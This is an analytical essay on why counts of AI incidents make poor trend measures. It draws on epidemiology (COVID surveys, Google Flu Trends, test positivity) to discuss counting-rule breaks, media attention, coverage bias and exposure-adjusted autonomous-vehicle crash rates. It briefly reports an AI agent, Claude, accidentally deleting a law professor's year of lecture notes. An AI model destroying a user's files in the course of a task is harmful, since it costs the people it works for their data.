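On 5 May 2024, AIAAIC held 905 entries and the AIID held 657, according to Agarwal and Nene. If the ratio was the same every year, a chart that switched from AIAAIC to the AIID would show a 27% fall at the switch. Stanford can avoid this by redrawing the whole chart from the AIID each time. But growth rates in older editions would still describe a different collection, so multiplying them by the newer rates would not give a valid figure for growth over a decade.

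### Marking, recounting and overlapping

The simplest way to deal with a break is to mark it. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began to include Hubei's clinically diagnosed cases in its daily *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 17 February, it explained on the first page that this accounted for the apparent large increase. Volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project recorded how each state defined its figures, with the state's own wording and the date someone last checked it. They published the record as *Annotations on COVID-19 state data definitions as of March 7, 2021* (2022), and noted that a state's definitions could make the difference between 5% and 20% positivity.

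Marking a break alerts readers to it but doesn't show how large it is. To find its size, an analyst can recount earlier periods under one rule, as Tsang and colleagues did for China. They had to use a model because nobody could go back and test patients from early January. Recounting is easier for the AI databases because most of the articles behind their entries still exist.

An organisation can also apply the old and new rules side by side for a while. WHO at first left out the clinically diagnosed cases "for consistency" and asked China when they had occurred. In its table for 14 February, WHO listed 48,548 laboratory-confirmed cases in China and 15,384 clinically diagnosed ones, for a total of 63,932. Readers could follow the count under either definition and calculate that the wider one raised the total by 32% on that date, although that percentage may not hold for long.

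The OECD states in its methodology that the AIM changed in November 2024, and it is recounting part of the earlier data. Users can view incidents and hazards separately, so they don't have to combine the two as the CDC combined different kinds of tests. The methodology lacks a comparison of the old and new classifiers on the same months of news, which would show how large the break in the counts is.

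For the AIID, Paeth and colleagues explain the difficult decisions but don't give the dates of rule changes or the counts before and after them. The editors could measure the effect of the changes by applying today's rules to a sample of submissions from, say, 2021, including some that the AIID rejected at the time. If the sample originally produced 100 incident IDs and produced 120 under today's rules, an analyst would raise the 2021 count by 20% before comparing it with the latest one.

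## Places, people and harms that go unrecorded

Even if editors applied one rule to every year's submissions, they would count only the events that someone had sent them. The people who submit events, and the newspapers they read, are far from a random sample of the world. Disease trackers that rely on volunteers have a similar problem, called self-selection. People who choose to take part may differ from everyone else in age, income or how often they fall ill. Comparisons with official case counts give some idea of when an unrepresentative group can still reveal a trend.

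### Symptom surveys in Ontario, Brazil and Lesotho

Symptom reports to Outbreaks Near Me had practically no relationship to confirmed COVID-19 cases in the Canadian province of Ontario. Maharaj, Parker and colleagues (2022) followed the project there from April 2020 to March 2021 in *Comparison of longitudinal trends in self-reported symptoms and COVID-19 case activity*. Anyone could fill in the questionnaire online and leave a mobile number to get text reminders. 67,693 people responded, about 6,500 in an average week. The correlation between the weekly share of respondents with COVID-like symptoms and the province's confirmed cases was 0.02.

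The survey overrepresented women, who made up 61% of respondents and 51% of Ontarians, and underrepresented people aged 19 or younger, who made up 4.5% of respondents and 22% of Ontarians. Areas with the most recent immigrants had 47% of confirmed cases. They were slightly overrepresented, with 31% of respondents and 27% of the population, so a shortage of respondents there doesn't explain the poor result. But the survey may have missed the residents of those areas who were most at risk, such as people without internet access or with little English.

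But the mix of respondents hardly changed during the year, and a stable bias should not have hidden the trend. The cause of people's symptoms did change, because rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, which often cause colds, began spreading in August 2020 and peaked in September. Reported symptoms had followed COVID-19 cases closely before these viruses began spreading, but not afterwards. A stricter definition of COVID-like illness also stopped following cases, although it had correctly excluded 95% of uninfected people in an earlier evaluation.

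Volunteers in some Brazilian cities did much better. The platform Brasil Sem Corona asked users daily about their symptoms and counted as a possible case anyone who had a fever and at least one other symptom, or a positive laboratory test. In *Participatory Surveillance for COVID-19 Trend Detection in Brazil*, Wittwer, Paolotti and colleagues (2023) compared seven months of data from 13,582 people in nine cities with the official infection rates. The results varied widely, as five of the cities show.

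| City | Reports | Reports per 100 inhabitants | Correlation with official rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresina | 27,558 | 3.17 | 0.82 |
| Caruaru | 10,279 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Santo André | 14,207 | 1.97 | 0.56 |
| São Paulo | 12,453 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Campinas | 2,006 | 0.17 | −0.34 |

Wittwer and colleagues conclude that high participation is essential. More reports certainly help. Campinas had about ten a day, and on 93% of days none was a possible case. But São Paulo had more reports than Caruaru and a much weaker correlation, so participation can't be the whole explanation. The platform didn't ask about age, sex or education, so nobody can check whether the users in Teresina were more typical than those in São Paulo. The researchers assumed from studies elsewhere that women, city dwellers and educated people were overrepresented.

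The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. In the top three cities, between 37% and 57% of the possible cases were people who had reported a positive laboratory test. The official figures also counted positive laboratory tests, so the comparison was partly between the official count and a sample of the same cases.

In Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, researchers picked adults at random from a nationally representative household survey and phoned them every week to ask whether anyone in the household had a fever, a dry cough or shortness of breath. Of those picked, 68% enrolled, and in a typical week about three-quarters of participants answered. Francis, Mwima and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) incidence data*, report a correlation of 0.67 between the survey's symptom rate and confirmed COVID-19 cases over a year, or 0.49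 when only the ranking of the weeks is compared. Much of the agreement came from one peak. Almost a quarter of the year's 11,177 cases fell in a single week of January 2021, and the survey's symptom rate reached its high of 3.2% the week after. The official count peaked again in June, but the survey's rate never rose above 1.5% that month.

Reports from self-selected volunteers in Teresina followed the official trend more closely than Lesotho's representative sample did, so random selection doesn't explain which surveys worked. How hard the trend was to match probably mattered more. The Brazilian series was short and the Lesotho series had one dominant peak, and two curves that rise and fall together once will correlate well even if they differ in many other ways. Ontario's survey had a harder test because it had to distinguish a second wave of COVID-19 from a large wave of colds.

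The official counts were a questionable standard for judging surveys. In Canada's first wave, only 2% to 9% of people with compatible symptoms got a test. Lesotho tested inconsistently at first, and because the health ministry's data were unavailable, Francis and colleagues used an international dataset compiled partly from news reports and Twitter. An accurate survey could correlate poorly with such counts if it found infections that testing missed.

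Survey data can also correlate well with official counts for the wrong reason. In Ontario, the share of respondents who reported close contact with a confirmed case correlated at 0.77 with official cases, but people could report such a contact only if the other person had been tested. Poor testing probably isn't the main reason the symptom data failed, though, because they matched the official count best in the early months, when tests were hard to get.

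### Why a quarter of a million answers were not enough

Researchers had a better benchmark for vaccination, because American authorities recorded the doses they gave. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures for the share of adults who had received at least one dose.

| Survey | Respondents | Error in May 2021, percentage points |
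|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4.2 |

The CDC's figures had flaws too, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey was still wrong by 14 to 20 points. Its margin of error was too small to see on a chart, because a conventional margin of error measures only chance, and chance could hardly affect the result with so many respondents. Bradley and colleagues call this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

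Facebook had invited a random sample of its users every day, but few responded, and those who did were unusually likely to be vaccinated. The much smaller Axios–Ipsos panel recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access at home. Weighting, which gives more influence to answers from underrepresented groups, only partly corrected the bias. The Facebook survey did not weight for education or race, but Household Pulse weighted for both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

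The researchers split the error into three factors:

total error = data quality defect × data scarcity × problem difficulty

The data quality defect is the correlation between whether a person's answer is recorded and what the answer is. It is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to respond. Data scarcity is the square root of the ratio of people left out to people included, which is about 32 for 250,000 respondents out of roughly 250 million adults. Problem difficulty is the standard deviation of the answers, about 0.5 when half the population is vaccinated. An error of 0.17 then requires a defect of only 0.17 ÷ (32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.011, which would be almost impossible to notice from the responses alone.

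The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample expected to have the same average squared error. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, it is roughly 0.25 divided by the square of the error, or 0.25 ÷ 0.17² ≈ 9. Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook survey's effective sample size below 10 in April 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result in India, where a Facebook-based survey of about 25,000 people was off by 37 points on average and a conventional survey of about 2,700 was off by 14.

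The people who ran the American Facebook survey objected that they had designed it to detect changes. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply to an earlier draft, describes a population with two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer. Suppose 20% of the first group is vaccinated at first and 60% later. The true rate rises from 15% to 45%, while the survey shows a rise from 18% to 54%. The error grows from 3 points to 9 although nobody's willingness to respond has changed. But the survey's figure is 1.2 times the true rate on both dates, so it correctly shows that vaccination tripled.

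This explains how both sides could be right. The survey did exaggerate the increase in percentage points, as Bradley and colleagues noted, but a ratio between two dates can be accurate despite the same bias. The growth figures people quote for AI incidents are ratios. In the real data, the relationship between the survey and the official rate looked steady for several months and then shifted in April and May 2021, perhaps because some hesitant people became more willing both to get vaccinated and to answer. The survey's designers had expected its errors to stay constant only "over relatively short periods of time", and comparisons of AI incidents usually span years.

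Size doesn't make an incident database representative either. The AIM has a larger total than the AIID, but its mix of countries and harms may be no closer to reality.

### Countries, languages and newspapers

Agarwal and Nene found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of the entries in the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. India had 21 entries and Canada 18, so Canada had about 30 times as many per inhabitant. Some of this gap may be real, because AI use differs between countries, but probably not all of it is.

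The AIID has no field for country, so Agarwal and Nene looked at the organisations that had deployed the AI systems. Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise, all American, accounted for nearly a quarter of the database's incidents. By March 2025, 35% of incidents involved at least one of 16 large technology companies as developer or deployer, according to Richards and colleagues. These shares don't show where people were harmed. If Facebook's software recommended violent posts in Ethiopia, for example, the incident would be counted under an American company even though the victims were Ethiopian.

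The AIID's sources show more clearly what it can miss. The eight websites that supplied the most articles were The Guardian, The Verge, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC, all of which publish in English from the United States or Britain. Richards and colleagues describe the database's media reports as almost exclusively English, although Atherton's searches of Balkan and Kosovar media have since changed that a little.

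An event in Jakarta or Lagos can still be recorded if an English-language newspaper covers it. Such coverage favours events that involve famous victims, large sums of money or products that British or American readers know. Richards and colleagues expect journalists everywhere to prefer surprising or controversial events, and to pay more attention to some groups of victims than to others.

Newspapers in different countries also focus on different AI risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarised the negative effects of AI in each article and sorted them into seven categories of risk. This produced 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles.

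Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as inequality and pollution, appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 26% of the Israeli articles and 16% of the Indian ones. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing outlets, but the victims they described often differed. Right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets complained of algorithms that refused mortgages to people of colour.

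The share of articles about malicious use was 39% in Australia and 31% in the United States. All the articles were in English and free to read. These percentages describe what journalists wrote about, including harms that had not yet happened, so they are not shares of incidents. Still, an editor who added a dozen Australian newspapers to an American list would probably find a different mix of harms as well as more of them. A chart of incidents by type could then show malicious use growing as a share of the total when only the list of newspapers had changed.

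### A security robot and a sepsis alarm

Some harms are hard to record in any country. Two AIID entries that Richards and colleagues discuss are worth comparing. In one, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre collided with a 16-month-old boy. In the other, a hospital algorithm meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised.

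The collision had a known date and place, an injured child and a visible robot. The child's parents could tell what had hit him without understanding the software. A journalist could report the collision quickly, and the robot's owner could hardly deny it.

A patient whose sepsis alarm fails to go off does not see the failure. Sepsis also kills people in hospitals that don't use AI, and doctors sometimes recognise it late even when a system works as intended. Each patient faces a somewhat higher risk of late treatment, and the harm becomes visible only when someone compares alarms with outcomes across many patients. Independent research of this kind brought the sepsis algorithm to public attention. Without it, the same patients would have been harmed, but the AIID would have had no entry.

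Even after such a study, the database may list the algorithm once, just like the robot. Suppose a faulty algorithm harms 200 patients a year for five years and researchers publish their results in the fourth. If the editors date the entry by publication, the yearly count is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, even though the number of patients harmed stayed the same.

Definitions can widen this gap. AIAAIC describes an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event", which fits the robot better than the alarm, although AIAAIC can list slower harms as controversies. Richards and colleagues add that databases are likely to leave out harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described. For example, if AI were gradually making doctors worse at reading scans, a database that relied on news stories might record nothing for years, then gain several entries at once when the first studies appeared.

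### When a database learns new languages

Editors can narrow the geographical gaps by reading more widely, but this raises the count. For example, if 15,000 harmful events happened worldwide every year, and a database that had relied on the English-language press started to cover other languages in the second year, it would record more events that year even though no more had happened.

| Where events happen | True number, each year | Recorded, year 1 | Recorded, year 2 |
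|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 5,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Spanish-speaking countries | 4,000 | 20 | 80 |
| All other countries | 6,000 | 6 | 60 |
| World | 15,000 | 226 | 340 |

The global count rises by 50% while the true number of events stays flat in every row. The database has improved, because it now records 2.3% of all events instead of 1.5%, and English-speaking countries dominate its entries less.

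If the editors then kept their coverage the same, the count would stay at 340 in the third year. But a database seldom adds all its languages at once. If it adds one or two a year, the count can keep rising for a decade with no increase in harm.

### A fixed panel

An analyst can avoid this error by measuring growth only within a fixed panel, a set of countries and news sources that editors search in the same way throughout the period. In the table, the panel would be the English-speaking countries, where the count was 200 in both years. Editors searched the Spanish-speaking countries more thoroughly in the second year, so adding them would make the panel's count rise from 220 to 280, or 27%, again with no increase in harm.

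To build a proper panel, a team would have to choose the outlets first, search each one's archive with the same terms for every year, and apply the same definition to the results. Incidents from other sources would stay in the database but would not count toward the growth figure. Filtering the existing AIID by newspaper would not be enough, because it contains only the Guardian articles that contributors happened to submit, and contributors may have read The Guardian more closely in some years than in others.

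Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles on their list, because the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall or registration page. If older articles are more likely to have disappeared, a panel built today would have too few incidents in its early years and would exaggerate growth. Starting a panel now and searching it every month would avoid this problem but would take at least two years to produce a yearly growth rate.

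A panel also has fewer incidents, so chance matters more. If the count rose from 40 to 52, the best estimate of growth would be 30%, but from random variation alone, the plausible range would run from a fall of about 14% to nearly a doubling. An analyst could reduce this uncertainty by adding outlets, but would have to search them for every year.

The biggest drawback of a panel is that it can't detect changes in countries outside it. Suppose harmful events in the "other countries" of the table doubled from 6,000 to 12,000. The world total would rise by 40%, but a panel of English-speaking countries would show no growth. The result should therefore be labeled as a trend for those countries' press. Editors could add a new country to the panel after searching it in the same way for two years, so that its first year of coverage never counted as growth.

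Even with a fixed list of sources, the probability that an incident is recorded can change, because a newspaper can stay on the list for ten years while its editors become far more interested in AI.

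## Media attention and counts as a share of news

Suppose 1,000 AI scams happen in a country every year. Its newspapers cover 20 of them one year, then hire reporters to specialise in AI and cover 60 the next. A database built from those newspapers would show scams tripling, even though the actual number had not changed.

Attention also affects which events journalists connect with AI. In November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas planned to cut 850 corporate jobs and outsource the work to Accenture in India, as part of a modernisation programme that included AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists this as an AI incident. The monitor draws only on news with an AI-related tag, and ten years earlier newspapers would probably have described similar cuts simply as outsourcing.

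A database can add to the media attention it depends on. One of Atherton's roundups for the AIID emphasised deepfake fraud, and The Guardian, one of the AIID's main sources, took up the analysis in an article in February 2026. If that article led other reporters to look for deepfake scams, the AIID's editors would have had more of them to add. In the next roundup on the AI Incident Database (2026) website, Atherton wrote that these scams "remain prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends", meaning trends in what the database takes in.

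### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from web searches what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. The CDC published the same share from medical reports, but a week or two later. Google's engineers chose search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures in earlier years, so the estimates depended on that relationship continuing.

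People also search for flu when they are healthy but worried. Suppose 1,000 people with flu and 500 healthy people search in an ordinary week. After a frightening news report, 2,000 healthy people search. The total doubles from 1,500 to 3,000, so a model fitted to ordinary weeks estimates twice as much flu, although the number of people with flu hasn't changed.

In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014). The problem had started well before that winter, as Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

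Many people blamed Google Flu Trends' overestimates on alarming news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season. Lazer and colleagues accepted that the coverage might have contributed, but argued that it could not explain two years of overestimates. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, so someone who asked a general question about flu might go on to search for treatments. In 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu itself did not increase. The researchers did not estimate how much of the error came from news coverage and how much from the search engine changes.

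The AIM is vulnerable to both kinds of error, because newspapers' interest in AI changes and the OECD changed its own software in 2024. Google's mistake came to light because the CDC kept publishing an independent figure. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the CDC's delayed data, and regularly recalibrating the model, would have worked substantially better than either source alone. The OECD has no equivalent of the CDC's data for AI harm as a whole.

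Abraham and colleagues include Google Trends data, which show how often people search for a term, in their statistical model of AI incident counts. They want to separate changes in risk from spikes in reporting. This could work if a single fatal robotaxi crash set off a wave of searches and led newspapers to report a dozen minor collisions that they would normally ignore. But if a software fault caused a dozen serious crashes, searches would also jump, and the model might wrongly attribute part of a real increase to publicity.

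### The AIM's count and its share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the AIM's entries into 14 themes and examines how each theme's share of coverage changed. According to press coverage of the paper, reported incidents rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, while their share of AI news fell slightly. The trade-press article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop* gives a similar 2025 average of about 330 a month.

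In the January 2026 conference talk *AI incidents analysis and trends*, OECD staff said that reported incidents were increasing but that their rate relative to all AI-related events "remains stable". The front page of the OECD's AIM says that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". A small decline in the share would fit both descriptions.

The incident count rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, a factor of about 3.5. If incidents stayed level or fell as a share of AI news events, the number of those events must have grown at least as fast.

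The count then peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to AI News, citing Stanford's AI Index. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives the six-month moving average as 326, almost the same as the average for 2025. On this evidence alone, January could have been a single unusually high month.

Later totals suggest that the AIM has since grown much faster than at its January peak, which works out at 14 a day. It added 20 to 25 incidents and hazards a day between spring and mid-November 2026. Its total then rose from 18,935 on 10 November to 19,660 on the OECD's front page of 5 December, or 29 a day. Some of the growth may come from the OECD relabelling older news.

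The two newer figures include hazards, while reports of the January peak call its entries incidents. Incidents made up 63% of all AIM entries in spring 2026, but only six of the 17 newest on 5 December. At 29 entries a day, those shares give about 18 and 10 incidents a day. The first is above the January peak and the second is below it, so it is unclear from the totals whether incidents alone have set a new record.

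The 11 newest hazards also show how closely the AIM follows public discussion. Three were warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Five were about fears that AI could break encryption, and two of those described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. In March, the OECD called the AIM a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources". By November, it had changed the description to the more accurate "automated media discourse monitor".

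The share may also have changed. The two daily outputs in the OECD methodology, around 10 and 30, probably come from different periods, because the first fits the 2025 average of about 11 a day and the second fits November 2026. The share has risen from about 1% to about 3% if the software still analyses only 1,000 events a day, but it has stayed at about 1% if the amount of AI news has tripled. The statement that the share has gone down was already on the front page in March, so it is weak evidence about the months since.

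### Shifts between themes

The OECD paper reports that some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some took up a declining share, and others came and went. It tracked themes including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. According to press coverage, the share for autonomous vehicles fell.

A theme's share of incidents can fall even as its number of incidents rises. Suppose 12 of the 92 monthly incidents in 2022 involved autonomous vehicles, and 24 of the 324 in 2025. The number of vehicle incidents would have doubled, while their share fell from 13% to 7%. Shares add up to 100%, so rapid growth in deepfake stories lowers the share of every other theme even if nothing else changes.

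The OECD's summary of the paper describes some risks as "gaining visibility relative to others" and says that others receive comparatively less coverage. Both statements are about media attention, not how often harm occurs. The themes can show policymakers what the public is hearing about, but a regulator who moved staff from vehicle safety to deepfakes because of them would be relying on newspapers' choices about what to cover.

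### Why the share is a poor correction

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI news articles seems to remove the effect of media attention. If newspapers write twice as much about every AI topic, both numbers double and the share stays the same. This share resembles test positivity, which divides positive tests by all tests.

But a negative test means that someone checked a person for the virus, whereas an article about a chipmaker's profits doesn't mean that a journalist checked whether AI had harmed anyone. The AIM's software checks every AI news event for signs of harm, but only after journalists have decided which harms to investigate and publish. The share of AI news events in which the software finds harm can change even if the proportion of the world's AI harm that reaches the news stays the same.

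The table below starts with a year in which 10,000 harmful events happen and newspapers cover 100 of them. Each other row shows a different possibility for the following year.

| | Harmful events | Stories about harm | All AI stories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Newspapers cover every AI topic twice as much | 10,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
| Harmful events and other AI news both double | 20,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
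| Only business coverage grows | 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Harm doubles but each event is half as likely to be covered, and business coverage grows | 20,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

When only business coverage grows, the share halves even though the amount of harm is unchanged. The raw count of 100 correctly showed no change, and the correction introduced an error. Investors' enthusiasm for AI could therefore make AI look safer.

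The share also stays at 1% whether newspapers double their coverage or harm doubles. An analyst with the count and the share for both years would see the same figures in either case. The bottom two rows are just as hard to tell apart, although one has twice as much harm as the other.

In the terms of the growth formula, the relationship is:

share₂ / share₁ = (true number₂ / true number₁) × (recording probability₂ / recording probability₁) ÷ (AI news₂ / AI news₁)

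The share follows the true number of harmful events only if the probability of recording an event grows exactly as fast as AI news. For the AIM, this would mean that each harmful event was about 3.5 times as likely to be recorded in 2025 as in 2022, and the true number had hardly changed. If the recording probability had stayed the same, the true number would have grown 3.5-fold. The actual growth could lie between these two, or be more than 3.5-fold if events had become less likely to be recorded.

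Nor does the share correct for the OECD's new software, which could have raised the count and the share together.

### When failures stop being news

Attention to one kind of harm can also fall while interest in AI as a whole keeps growing. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing biases in the AIID. More interest in AI leads to more reports, but each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that the resulting underreporting "heavily dominates". McGregor is one of the many co-authors, but this is a judgement, as they measured neither effect.

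In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He later recovered the files, and the OECD lists the event as an AI incident. The deletion probably would not have made the news if it had happened to someone less prominent, and in a few years a similar loss may not be reported even when it happens to a professor.

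Suppose AI agents delete important files belonging to 1,000 people in one year and newspapers report 5% of the cases, or 50. Two years later, 10,000 people lose files this way, but newspapers report only 0.3% of the cases, or 30. The count of reported cases falls by 40% while the true number rises tenfold.

Journalists may also begin to cover a common harm as a trend instead of reporting each case. One of the AIM's entries for early December describes a scammer who targeted an 81-year-old man in Taiwan with AI-generated photographs. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. Another covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with millions of victims and estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Each counts as one entry, so the count could fall as fraud spread if Brazilian newspapers switched from covering such scams one by one to mostly publishing national estimates.

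The same may be happening with autonomous vehicles. One March 2026 entry in the OECD's AIM covers many Tesla and Waymo crashes in Austin and a Waymo car's disruption of a construction site in Nashville. A minor robotaxi collision was more newsworthy when few cities had robotaxis, so vehicle stories' share may have declined partly because journalists lost interest. Improvements in safety could also have caused the decline.

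The AIM's two series show that the media reported far more AI incidents in 2025 than in 2022, and that AI news as a whole grew at least as fast. If journalists had simply turned from writing about AI products to writing about AI harm, incidents would have taken up a growing share of AI news. The measured share did not grow, which is evidence against that explanation unless the OECD's change of software distorted the share. The series don't show whether harmful events became more common or newspapers covered more of the events that were already happening. A researcher could test this by taking events known from a source other than the news and checking what share of them newspapers covered each year.

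## More use or more danger: dividing by exposure

Even a complete list of harmful events would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because people now use it far more than they did. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they compare places of different sizes. Suppose that in one month a city of a million people has 2,000 flu cases and a town of 10,000 has 100. Although the city has more cases, a resident of the town is five times as likely to catch flu (1% against 0.2%). Epidemiologists therefore divide the cases in each place by the population at risk, meaning the people who could have caught the disease. They leave out people who are already immune, because including them would make the risk to everyone else look smaller than it is.

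Dividing harm by exposure also works for comparing two years in one place. As with the stolen bicycles, total harm can rise while the rate falls if exposure grows faster than harm. A hospital needs the total to plan its beds, but someone deciding whether to get into a robotaxi cares more about the rate.

Flu cases and residents are both fairly easy to define. For AI, an analyst has to choose whether to measure exposure by users, conversations, miles, decisions or money spent, and these can grow at very different speeds.

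### A method for classifying trends

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Writing these four parts down stops an analyst from counting suicides linked to chatbots in one year and all complaints about chatbots in the next. The first two parts also define the exposure, which determines the denominator.

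The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. In tier 1, an authoritative source has already counted the harm or exposure. In tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user figures. In tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or they can't agree. The result gets the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates, so a crash rate based on excellent crash records and a rough guess of miles driven is rated only as highly as the guess.

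The two trends lead to one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't estimate a trend, or can't distinguish it from no change, they can't classify the case. Total harm may still be growing quickly in the "mitigating" category.

Because the estimates are uncertain, the researchers also calculate a probability for each category. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor. An estimate of 100 with a factor of 2 has a 95% chance of lying between 50 and 200. A computer draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. When the direction of a trend differs between draws, the method moves probability to "unclassifiable". The researchers offer no formula for choosing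 the factors, so the percentages depend on the analyst's judgement of how wrong the estimates might be.

### Autonomous vehicle crashes per million miles

This method works best for autonomous vehicles, because companies have to report their crashes whether or not newspapers cover them. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

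| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | about 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Mengesha and colleagues classify this as mitigating with a probability of 91%, compared with 6.9% for unclassifiable and 2.1% for escalating. These figures assume an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 for the crashes and 1.5 for the miles.

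Miles driven are harder to establish than crash counts. Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. For 2024, the researchers used running totals from the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group whose members had driven 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Linear interpolation between such totals gives about 57 million miles for 2024.

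The association's figures stopped in May 2025, so the researchers used figures from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator. Waymo announced 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, so it had probably reached about 170 million by the end of December. To scale this up to the whole industry, the researchers tried two estimates of Waymo's share of autonomous miles, its 49% of the association's total in May 2025 and its 68% of the crash reports, and averaged the results. That gave about 300 million miles in all, 187 million of them in 2025.

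The 68% is Waymo's share of crashes, and it equals Waymo's share of miles only if its vehicles crash as often per mile as its competitors' do. An analyst measuring crash rates shouldn't assume that. If Waymo's cars crash less often, its share of miles is higher than 68%, and the industry's total mileage is lower than the researchers thought.

Still, the crash rate falls from 2024 to 2025 with either share. Using 49% alone gives 234 million miles for 2025 and 4.4 crashes per million. Using 68% alone gives 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million, compared with 9.4 in 2024. The rate falls even if we assume that every other company stopped driving in May 2025. Those companies had driven about 74 million miles by then, and adding Waymo's 170 million gives a total of 244 million by December, or 131 million for the year. The rate is then 7.8, a fall of 17% instead of 42%.

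Later figures also fit the researchers' estimate. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* cites a report's figure of 360 million miles for all self-driving vehicles in the United States.

### The crash rule changed in June 2025

The crash count is more doubtful than its tier 1 rating suggests, because NHTSA changed the reporting rule on 16 June 2025. The 2024 figure includes only reports made under the old rule, while the 2025 figure combines reports made under both rules.

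Under the old rule, companies had to report any crash that damaged property, however slightly. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still requires them to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They now have to report lesser crashes only if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their own vehicle hit the other one. If a driver reversed into a stationary robotaxi and scratched its bumper, the company would have had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July.

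NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it made this change to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle struck a stationary one, because "fender benders" seldom help it find defects.

The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting. Previously, if two companies were connected with one vehicle, both had to report its crashes. General Motors, for example, reported the crashes of its subsidiary Cruise a second time. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurers' institute, reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. It then excluded about a quarter of those because the event was not really a crash, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving. If the 537 for 2024 still include duplicates, part of the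 fall in the rate comes from the end of duplicate reporting.

Both changes reduce the 2025 count relative to 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues don't mention the amendment among the limitations of the crash data. Waymo (2025), however, warned in its release notes that property-damage counts from before and after the amendment were not directly comparable, and announced that it would stop comparing them with human drivers' crashes.

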